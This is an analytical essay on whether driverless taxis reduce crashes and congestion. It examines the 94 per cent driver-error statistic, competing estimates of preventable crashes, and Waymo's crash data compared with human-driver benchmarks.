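# Driverless Cars as an Answer to Driver Error and Congestion: The Arguments For and Against

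## What is claimed for driverless cars, and the terms of the argument

A driverless car is a car whose computer does all the driving under set conditions, with no human supervising. Most of those on public roads in 2026 are taxis that passengers hire through a phone app, which the press calls robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Supporters say these cars can reduce crashes and congestion. Critics dispute the evidence, and some also have objections that don't depend on it.

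People drive badly and inconsistently, and the simplest argument for driverless cars is that computers could do better. Robin Li, head of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made most of this argument in a speech at a business summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC in November 2026. 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year and that automated driving could help by reducing human error. He added that driverless taxis already have a safety record about ten times that of human drivers, and that he hoped more countries would allow them. The report doesn't define a crash or give a comparison group for the "ten times" figure, so the claim is hard to assess.

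The argument also has supporters who do not sell driverless cars. One is David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he called Waymo's cars safer, on a limited scale, than human drivers, "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention".

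### The separate claims

Taken apart, the argument makes five claims:

1. Most crashes come from lapses of human attention and judgement, and a computer does not get tired, drunk or distracted.
2. People brake and speed up unevenly, which breaks up the flow of traffic, and a computer can drive more steadily.
3. With computers driving, there would be fewer crashes.
4. There would also be less congestion.
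5. Cities should therefore admit driverless cars.

A computer could be more attentive and steadier than any person and still not reduce crashes, because it could introduce serious errors of its own. Computers do introduce some. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a number of taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, put the number at about a hundred. The police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). One stranded passenger rang customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A fault in a shared system can stop a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers fall asleep one at a time. The Wuhan stoppage is weak evidence about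 safety, since nobody was hurt, but it does show that removing the driver's errors does not remove all errors.

Steadier driving reduces congestion only if the amount of driving stays about the same. If cheap and restful travel brings more cars onto the road, the road can still fill up even if each car drives smoothly. So the safety claim could be right even if the congestion claim is wrong, and a city could end up with fewer injuries but slower buses.

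Facts about crashes and traffic are not enough to decide whether to allow driverless cars. Even if the cars are safer and traffic improves, a city might hesitate over taxi drivers' jobs, or over who is responsible for a death when nobody was driving. People who accept the same crash statistics can therefore disagree about allowing the cars. Some objections are factual, for example that the crash comparison is unfair or that the traffic gains vanish outside experiments. Moral objections concern who bears the risk, whether a machine may impose it, and whether people should remain free to drive. Legal objections concern liability and rules that assume a human driver. Political objections concern who decides and who loses income, and better sensors would not resolve them.

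### The levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the scale that regulators and companies use to sort cars by how driving is divided between the person and the machine.

| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, one of the two | Drive, and do the rest |
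| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch all the time and be ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives itself in specified conditions | Stay in the driver's seat and take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in specified conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, and Level 3 cars are very rare, so the practical divide is between Level 2, known in the literature as driver assistance, and Level 4, the driverless car. Ordinary buyers can already get Level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise.

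The "specified conditions" of Level 4 are a real limit. They usually include a mapped service area, and the operator can tighten them at will. Waymo kept its California cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Level 4 cars also still need some human help. Waymo's remote staff helped its California cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times for every hundred rides. They help when a car is stuck or its software is uncertain, but they do not watch the road continuously, as the driver of a Level 2 car must.

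Evidence about driver assistance cannot be used for driverless cars because the crash record of a Level 2 car reflects a person and a machine together. IIHS points to two risks specific to this arrangement. Supervising is monotonous, so drivers' attention flags, and many drivers trust the system too much. These risks make the combined record worse than the machine's might be alone. But the driver also catches some of the machine's mistakes, which makes the machine look better than it is. The combined record therefore cannot show how the computer would perform alone, and a fatal crash in a car with driver assistance tells us little about driverless taxis.

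A driverless taxi's good record is also no reason to think that a private car with driver assistance, used anywhere its owner likes, will do as well. The taxi carries expensive sensors, stays inside its service area and has a company to maintain it. The two are easy to confuse because one company may offer both. Tesla, for example, sells driver assistance to the public and has run some taxis without supervision since January 2026.

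Results from test cars with a paid supervisor at the wheel belong with neither group, because the software may be meant for Level 4 but a human is supposed to be watching.

### Terms

The dispute over evidence is largely a dispute about what to count, and a few terms of measurement recur in it.

- *Rider-only miles* are miles that a car covers with no human driver in it, whether or not a passenger is aboard. By mid-2026 Baidu's cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres under computer control, according to FintecDaily, but only the 240 million or so that were fully driverless would count.
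- The *human benchmark* is the crash rate one would expect of human drivers on the same kinds of roads over the same distance. For a taxi that works only in central San Francisco, the right benchmark is people driving in central San Francisco, not the average for the whole United States.
- *Vehicle miles travelled* means the total distance that all vehicles cover, whoever is or is not inside. A taxi that drives three miles to fetch someone and then carries them four adds seven.
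- *Empty miles* are miles a taxi drives without a passenger, while waiting for a request or on the way to a pick-up. In California they made up 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026, by Hubbard's account.
- *Induced travel* is the trips that people make only because travelling has become easier or cheaper. Someone who would have stayed at home rather than drive an hour to dinner now goes, and sleeps on the way back.
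- A *traffic wave* is a stop-and-go jam that arises from drivers' uneven braking and speeding up, with no accident or bottleneck behind it. One driver on a busy motorway brakes a little too hard, the next brakes harder, and some way back the traffic comes to a halt for no visible reason.

The human benchmark is the hardest of these to get right, because people and companies do not report the same things. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported, including a third of those that injure someone. American rules, by contrast, long required operators of driverless cars to log very small events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. A raw comparison would therefore count nearly every bump involving a driverless car but only a portion of the more serious human crashes. Researchers have to discard the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not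 have reported, which requires judgement case by case. They also need to know how far the driverless cars travelled. IIHS found that Waymo was the only company operating in the United States that disclosed its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the others.

Three further terms belong to the moral and political side.

- A *responsibility gap* is a situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. A car misjudges a cyclist in a way that its engineers could not have foreseen, and there was no driver.
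- *Positive risk balance* is the condition that a driverless car cause less harm overall than human drivers do. If people would have killed ten over some distance and the cars kill four, the cars meet it, even if those four would have been perfectly safe among human drivers.
- *Cost–benefit analysis* is a method that puts money values on a project's gains and losses and compares the totals. A city might set the value of injuries avoided and minutes saved against fares lost by its buses.

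### The size of the problem

Li's figure of a million road deaths a year is about right. The World Health Organization estimated roughly 1.19 million worldwide in 2021. In the United States, where most of the evidence on driverless taxis comes from, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated 39,345 deaths in 2024, or about 1.2 for every 100 million miles driven.

At the American rate, ordinary driving kills many people in total, but deaths are rare per mile. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026. Human drivers at the national average would have had three or four deaths over that distance, though city taxis do not drive an average mix of roads. With an expected number that small, a difference of one or two deaths could be luck. A lower rate of less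 serious crashes can therefore be shown long before a lower rate of deaths, and claims about lives saved are mostly extrapolations from those crashes.

The traffic-data company INRIX estimated that the typical American driver lost 43 hours to congestion in 2024, at a cost to the country of more than $74 billion. Such dollar totals are less certain than death counts because they depend on what an hour is worth. They also rest on the assumption that the person in the jam is driving. A passenger who can read or sleep loses less from the same delay, but this also weakens one of the main reasons to stay off crowded roads.

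### Where driverless taxis run in late 2026

Most of the services are in the United States and China. Waymo operated in 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, with 15 more listed as next, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa began only at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Las Vegas followed two weeks later.

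The number of cities overstates how widely the cars have spread. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. Those three places had roughly 70% of the cars, while Denver and San Antonio had a few dozen each.

Waymo was giving about half a million paid rides a week by June. In September it gave 1,528,823 in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record for the state, according to Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's data. The business still loses a great deal of money. Hong reports that the division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that contains Waymo and some smaller ventures had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter.

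Tesla runs a smaller service in Texas and Florida, and Amazon's Zoox is also active. Together, driverless cars are still a tiny part of traffic. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places, a ratio of less than one mile to four thousand. The share has grown since, but it is still too small for anyone to observe directly what a city full of driverless cars would be like.

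Baidu has the widest reach outside America. Its Apollo Go service covered 30 cities by October 2026, some of them only test sites, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. It carries paying passengers without a driver in Dubai, where it has doubled its fleet, and is testing in London and Hong Kong. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, while Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone over the same months. Baidu's service in Wuhan resumed in August after a four-month halt, at first only in outlying districts. Pony.ai and WeRide are the other well-known Chinese operators.

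Elsewhere, driverless services are mostly still at the planning stage. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but by the middle of that month the authorities had not issued a permit (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*, 2026). The company aims to open in Tokyo in 2027 (Herger, *Waymo Aims to Launch in Tokyo in 2027*, 2026). In August it announced that it would begin in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

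### What each case tests

Ten cases bear on different parts of the argument. The claim about human attention rests mainly on the often-repeated figure that driver error causes 94 per cent of crashes, and Waymo's crash record is the best test so far of whether crashes fall when a computer drives. Experiments with steadily driven cars in stop-and-go traffic test the claim about smoothness, and California's data on empty miles test whether smoother driving would still reduce congestion once the extra travel is counted. The proposal to outlaw human driving is the most extreme form of the safety claim, and tests whether safety can outweigh the freedom to drive. A pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 raises the question of who is responsible for the harm, while Germany's ethics rules address whether reducing total harm justifies putting particular people at risk. Cost–benefit studies are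 attempts to calculate whether a city gains. The issue in Minneapolis is whether a driverless car should have to carry a paid human monitor, and New York's dispute of 2026 tests whether a good safety record is enough to persuade a city to accept the cars.

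## The claim that driver error causes 94 per cent of crashes

The 94 per cent figure comes from a careful government survey, but the survey did not measure how many crashes drivers cause, let alone how many a computer would avoid. If driver error did cause 94 per cent of crashes, a computer that made none of those errors would leave only six crashes in every hundred.

Similar figures had been around for decades. In *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, Smith (2013) collected sources, going back to a 1979 Indiana study, for the claim that "some ninety percent" of crashes result at least partly from human error. He thought the claim was a good starting point for discussing automation but should not settle the discussion.

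### How the survey worked

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, surveyed the causes of crashes from 2005 to 2007 and described its method in a 2008 report to Congress, the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. Researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it, since evidence disappears and people's accounts change once they have had time to think. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 items of information.

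The study included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance crew attended, and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing. Its national estimates come from 5,471 such crashes, weighted to represent about 2.2 million. The sample therefore leaves out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving is most common, and it mostly predates the smartphone. Fewer than one in a hundred of the drivers involved died, although people often apply the 94 per cent figure to deaths.

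For each crash the researchers reconstructed a chain of events. They identified the "critical event" that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane. Then they chose a "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one per crash. They recorded everything else that might have raised the risk, such as rain or worn tyres, as an "associated factor".

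The 94 per cent is the share of crashes in which the critical reason was assigned to a driver. NHTSA's two-page summary *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) made the figure famous and gave it a margin of error of 2.2 points. Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons accounted for about 2 per cent each. Of the crashes assigned to drivers, 41 per cent involved recognition errors (distraction, inattention, failing to look properly), 33 per cent decision errors (driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap) and 11 per cent performance errors such as oversteering. Another 7 per cent involved incapacity, mostly sleep or sudden illness, and 8 per cent involved other errors. Even by these figures, recognition errors and incapacity, the lapses that people most expect a computer to remove, account for fewer than half of all crashes.

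The same summary cautions that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", and that it does not assign fault. Researchers also checked the vehicles only from the outside, so they could miss hidden mechanical faults. Readers have missed both points. In testimony attached to a copy of the NHTSA summary in the papers of Maine's legislature, a citizen uses the figures to argue that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety.

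Two crashes show how much depended on the researcher's choice. In one, a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres skidded in heavy rain as its driver accelerated to overtake. The researcher recorded a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions", as the critical reason and listed the tyres as an associated factor. Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at IIHS, quotes the file of the other crash in her talk *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022). A Toyota with no rear tread slid on standing water while travelling near the speed limit, and the researcher chose the tyres as the critical reason and listed speed as an associated factor. The circumstances were nearly the same, but only the first crash counts towards the 94 per cent. NHTSA acknowledged that picking a single reason can be subjective.

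### From "critical reason" to "due to human error"

The caution disappeared as the figure spread. Automotive Fleet's *Nation's Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022) quotes the line "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" from a section of NHTSA's website on the safety potential of automated vehicles. Dan Albert recounts in a book on the American car that Elaine Chao, then Transportation Secretary, used the number to introduce federal rules meant to encourage driverless cars. *Autonomous Driving*, from the research institute Fraunhofer, rejects the inference that people then draw, that driverless cars will be "almost 20 times safer".

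The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates transport disasters. In Streetsblog's interview *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she said that promoters of automated vehicles had used the figure to argue that their cars would simply fix the problem. She also thought it excused planners, designers, engineers and regulators from responsibility. NHTSA had dropped the figure from its site days after she first complained to the Associated Press. Homendy accepted that road users bear some responsibility, but she offered no percentage of her own.

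### Why 94 per cent is not the avoidable share

A flawless driver would probably have avoided most of the crashes in the survey, including many that involved slippery roads or bad tyres, so 94 per cent may be a reasonable estimate of the share that perfect driving could prevent. But new tyres or a road designed for lower speeds would also have prevented some of those crashes. Because the shares that different remedies could prevent overlap, they can add up to far more than 100 per cent, and a high share for drivers doesn't imply a low share for roads.

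Road design can also cause the driver error that researchers record. David Zipper gives an example in an essay excerpted in Hot Air's *The deadly myth that human error causes most car crashes* (2021). A man drives at the 40 mph limit in fog. The limit drops to 25 at the edge of a town, but the lanes don't narrow and the only sign is partly hidden. He keeps going at 40 and hits a pedestrian at a crossing without a traffic light. Under the survey's method, researchers would assign the critical reason to the driver.

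The survey was poorly suited to catching this kind of influence. Researchers named road design as the critical reason in only 3 of the 5,471 crashes. They noted road-related factors for about 16 per cent of vehicles, but three-quarters of these were wet or slippery surfaces. They could blame the road when a defect was obvious. In one case, leaves had completely covered a stop sign, and the researcher attributed the crash to the sign. NHTSA's list of factors includes narrow roads and blocked views, but not wide, straight streets that encourage speeding.

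Comparisons between countries suggest that roads and vehicles matter a lot. According to Zipper's essay in RealClearPolicy, *The Deadly Myth That Error Causes Most Car Crashes* (2021), road deaths in the European Union fell by 36 per cent between 2010 and 2020, while American deaths rose by more than 10 per cent over a decade. He credits European rules that make vehicles safer for pedestrians and cyclists, and governments that alter roads after crashes. The comparison isn't controlled, since Europeans also travelled much less in 2020 because of the pandemic. Still, it seems unlikely that American drivers became careless enough, relative to Europeans, to explain the whole gap.

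The 94 per cent figure also leaves out the errors that computers introduce. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorts failures of automated driving into six types: localization (the car misjudges where it is), perception, prediction, planning, control and system. Most of these have close human counterparts. The study drew on California's reports of test cars leaving automated mode, but only 4 per cent gave a distinct description of what happened, so they can't show how common each failure is. Missy Cummings, an engineer who had worked at NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that human errors in coding replace human errors in driving. In one incident the article describes, a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco street and held up traffic because its back door wasn't fully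 closed.

### The one-third estimate

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) of IIHS tried to estimate how many crashes a computer's better attention would prevent. They used the same government survey, with its more than 5,000 case files. They considered all the driver-related factors in each crash, whereas NHTSA's headline figure used only the critical reason, and sorted the factors into five classes. They then assumed that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, and that such cars would prevent any crash involving an incapacitated driver and any crash in which the driver made only sensing errors.

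| Class of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other driver error | Distraction, blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
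| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, or what someone else will do | 17% |

The top two rows add up to 33 per cent, the share of crashes that better sensing and freedom from incapacity would prevent by themselves. The other 67 per cent could still happen if the cars otherwise made the same choices as people. The lower three rows overlap because one crash can involve several errors. IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) gives a breakdown without overlaps, which attributes 61 per cent of crashes to poor driving decisions of all kinds, 4 per cent to unknown factors and 2 per cent to vehicle failure.

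Some of the assumptions behind this estimate raise it and others lower it. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains that preventing even a third of crashes would take perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned, and Baidu's stalled taxis in Wuhan show that this is too much to expect. But the method also treats a crash as unavoidable whenever some other driver error was present. A driver who was both distracted and speeding might well have braked in time if they had been looking, so a third is probably too low for a car with near-perfect sensors.

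### PAVE's reply

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, or PAVE, is a coalition of companies, non-profit groups and universities that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles. On the day the study came out, PAVE (2020) objected that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. The study had linked speeding to 23 per cent of crashes and illegal manoeuvres to 15. PAVE added these 38 points to the third already counted and got 72 per cent. (It started from 34, the total in the study's first version, which The Auto Channel's *IIHS Says Autonomous Vehicles Have Crashes Too* (2020) reprints.)

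The objection is fair, but the sum is generous. Some crashes involved more than one bad decision. In Mueller's slides, the four most common bad decisions add up to 44 per cent of crashes, though only 41 per cent of crashes involved any. PAVE also assumed that removing the speeding removes the crash, even if the driver made other mistakes. The study assumed the opposite, and the true figure for crashes with several errors must lie somewhere between. "Speeding" here includes driving too fast for the conditions, so a car that merely obeyed the posted limit would still have some of these crashes. The Toyota with the bald tyres, for example, was doing roughly the legal speed. The study counted crashes, but PAVE wrote of preventing road deaths.

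Both sides accept that a car that always drives cautiously would avoid far more than a third of crashes. They dispute the figure because they disagree about what companies will build. Jessica Cicchino, who co-wrote the study, told Reuters that the goal was to show what happens "if you don't deal with those issues", according to CarSifu's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes PAVE's reply that this is like saying a marble won't roll far if it isn't round. PAVE added that no developer had even hinted at letting riders choose speed over safety.

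So the gap between 33 and 72 per cent depends largely on whether the car will keep to the speed limit, slow down further when conditions call for it and leave a safe distance, even when a passenger in a hurry would rather it didn't. IIHS wanted cars to go more slowly than a human driver would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor, which some passengers would hate. PAVE's confidence is easier to share for taxis, where the company sets the driving style and is responsible for the whole fleet, than for private cars, whose makers must please buyers. Waymo's taxis seem to have beaten the one-third estimate, since IIHS found in 2026 that they had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. But much of the gain from obeying speed limits doesn't require a computer driver, because mandatory speed limiters could make human drivers obey them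 too.

### A hundred crashes

If driverless cars covered a distance over which human drivers would have 100 crashes, the number of crashes left would depend on how many of the 100 involve errors that the cars are designed to avoid (the share addressed), how often the cars avoid those errors, and how many new crashes they add.

Crashes left = 100 − (share addressed × success rate) + new crashes

The first three rows below use the figures already given and assume perfect performance. The other three use invented figures for success rates and new crashes, for illustration.

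| Case | Share addressed | Success rate | New crashes | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 94 per cent taken literally | 94 | 100% | 0 | 6 |
| IIHS's estimate | 33 | 100% | 0 | 67 |
| PAVE's estimate | 72 | 100% | 0 | 28 |
| Cautious car, imperfect | 72 | 80% | 5 | 47 |
| Car that takes human risks, imperfect | 33 | 80% | 5 | 79 |
| Car that takes human risks, unreliable | 33 | 60% | 25 | 105 |

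In the last case the roads become more dangerous, even though the car has no driver who could be drunk or asleep. In the two cases before it, cautious programming prevents more crashes than perfect sensing. If the car that takes the same risks as human drivers succeeded every time, instead of 80 per cent of the time, it would prevent about 7 more crashes, whereas making it cautious would prevent 32 more.

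These figures assume that people travel as far as before. If easier travel increases distance by a fifth and crashes rise in proportion, the cautious car would have 57 crashes instead of 47. The car that takes risks as human drivers do would have 94 instead of 79, almost as many as human drivers had at the start.

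## Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough for measured crash figures to replace hypothetical ones. IIHS found that their police-reportable crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers', and Waymo's own researchers found an even larger reduction in crashes that hurt people. The reliability of these figures depends mostly on the human benchmark, which is harder to calculate than the taxis' own crash rate.

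### Building the human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with the number of vehicles in police-recorded crashes in the counties where the taxis run, and divide by the miles people drove there. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

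The researchers then limit the human data to passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use before 2025. They also adjust for where in each city the taxis go. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown, and do 80 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average across the city is 2.8. But a taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8, the rate people would have if they divided their driving the same way.

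Waymo then corrects the human benchmark for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Using a federal estimate, it puts these at 32 per cent of all injury crashes. If that is right, the police hear of only 68 in every 100, and the benchmark has to rise by nearly half. Waymo applies the correction only to the benchmark for all injury crashes. It leaves the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries unchanged, which if anything favours the human drivers.

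The last choice is which crashes to count, and Waymo reports three main outcomes:

- *Any reported injury* covers the most crashes, so a difference shows up soonest. But it depends on who complains of pain, and on the uncertain correction for unreported crashes.
- *Airbag deployment* needs no one's judgement, since an airbag either fires or it doesn't.
- *Serious injury or worse* means that the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. These crashes matter most and are the rarest.

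In each case Waymo counts the crash whoever was at fault, and uses the worst injury to anyone involved, including people outside the taxi.

### Waymo's results

Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million rider-only miles, driven up to the end of January 2025. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo's crash rate was statistically significantly lower than the benchmark on all three outcomes. The largest difference was at intersections, where its rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99). Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower. In none of the eleven crash types studied did Waymo do significantly worse than human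 drivers.

Waymo has since used the same method to extend the figures to cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. The table compares its injury crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance, based on the benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
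| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In all, Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers, 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag fired, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure works out to about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The count of 3 could still rise a little, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it gets the police report.

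Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving software has the least control over these, because the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the industry newsletter Understanding AI, covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or fired an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

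Passengers cause some of the harm too. In an earlier review by the same newsletter, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, three of the 45 most serious crashes happened because someone opened a taxi door into another road user's path. Two of those three were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries. Waymo's cars warn exiting passengers about approaching traffic, but passengers can ignore the warning.

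### The insurers' count

In *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by cutting the driverless count instead of raising the human one. They began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and removed duplicates to leave 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that weren't crashes, or in which a person had been driving, which left 736.

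For each of the 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted all 159, or 22 per cent of the total. This low share is believable because Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Of the 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

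| Urban area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure, which IIHS gives as 4 per cent in its press release, is based on only two crashes. With one crash fewer, Waymo's crash rate there would have been 48 per cent lower than human drivers', and with one more, 55 per cent higher. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes and is more reliable, but allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could still be anywhere from about 4 to 58 per cent.

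The overall figure is more reliable. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles among the four areas differently, which can distort a combined rate. Applying each area's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there corrects for this and gives about 192 expected police-reported crashes. Waymo had 64, one-third as many.

The weak point of the comparison is the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 collisions in the sample. Counting all of them would make Waymo's rate 83 per cent higher than the human one, while counting only the 25 the researchers were sure about would make it 88 per cent lower. To erase Waymo's advantage, they would have had to count about 190, three times as many as they did. One check suggests that they counted too many rather than too few, since the companies' reports mention police involvement in only 68 per cent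 of the crashes coded "yes" and 42 per cent of those coded "maybe".

The study also found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. Waymo's rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85 per cent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Only three crashes involved cyclists and one involved a pedestrian, too few to draw conclusions from, so the evidence for those groups comes from Waymo's larger dataset.

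### Why the two counts disagree about San Francisco

Waymo estimates that it reduces injury crashes by 90 per cent in San Francisco, while the rates that Teoh and colleagues report imply a reduction of about 76 per cent. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, however, Waymo's method gives the smaller reduction, which suggests that the company did not choose it to flatter its record.

| Area | Reduction in injury crashes, IIHS data | Reduction, Waymo's data | Human injury rate, IIHS | Human injury rate, Waymo, before the correction |
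|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 82% | 71% | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 78% | 65% | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| San Francisco | 76% | 90% | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The last two columns give crashed vehicles per million miles. The final column is Waymo's published benchmark multiplied by 0.68, which removes its allowance for unreported crashes. The two sets of researchers used somewhat different years, but their figures for human drivers nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure for human drivers is three and a half times the other researchers' figure.

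Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the area used for the human benchmark. Waymo's taxis worked roughly within the city of San Francisco, but Teoh and colleagues had to use mileage for the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Driving in a dense city is riskier per mile than driving in its suburbs, so their benchmark probably understates the crash rate of human drivers in the city. The official mileage for the area also jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, which may be an error. If it had stayed at the 2023 level, Waymo's advantage in all crashes there would have been 41 per cent instead of 35. Waymo's figure of 90 per cent depends on how well its researchers adjusted for the streets the taxis use. The true figure is probably between the two estimates.

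### Objections to the comparison

The average driver is a low bar because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or racing. Teoh and colleagues say that beating the benchmark does not make a car "safe", though it does compare the car with how people actually drive. Waymo similarly defends the benchmark as a measure of the change from the status quo. It has also modelled a driver who is sober and watching the road, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers without knowing how many miles they cover.

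A rough version of the stricter test cuts the human rate of 4.06 by a third, the reduction Mueller and colleagues expected from better sensing and no driver incapacity. That gives about 2.7, and Waymo's 1.28 is still less than half of it. The estimate is rough because the third comes from an older and more severe set of crashes, but drunk and inattentive drivers don't seem to explain most of the gap. Waymo also says there are no public crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, which matters in New York, where the cars would compete with professional drivers.

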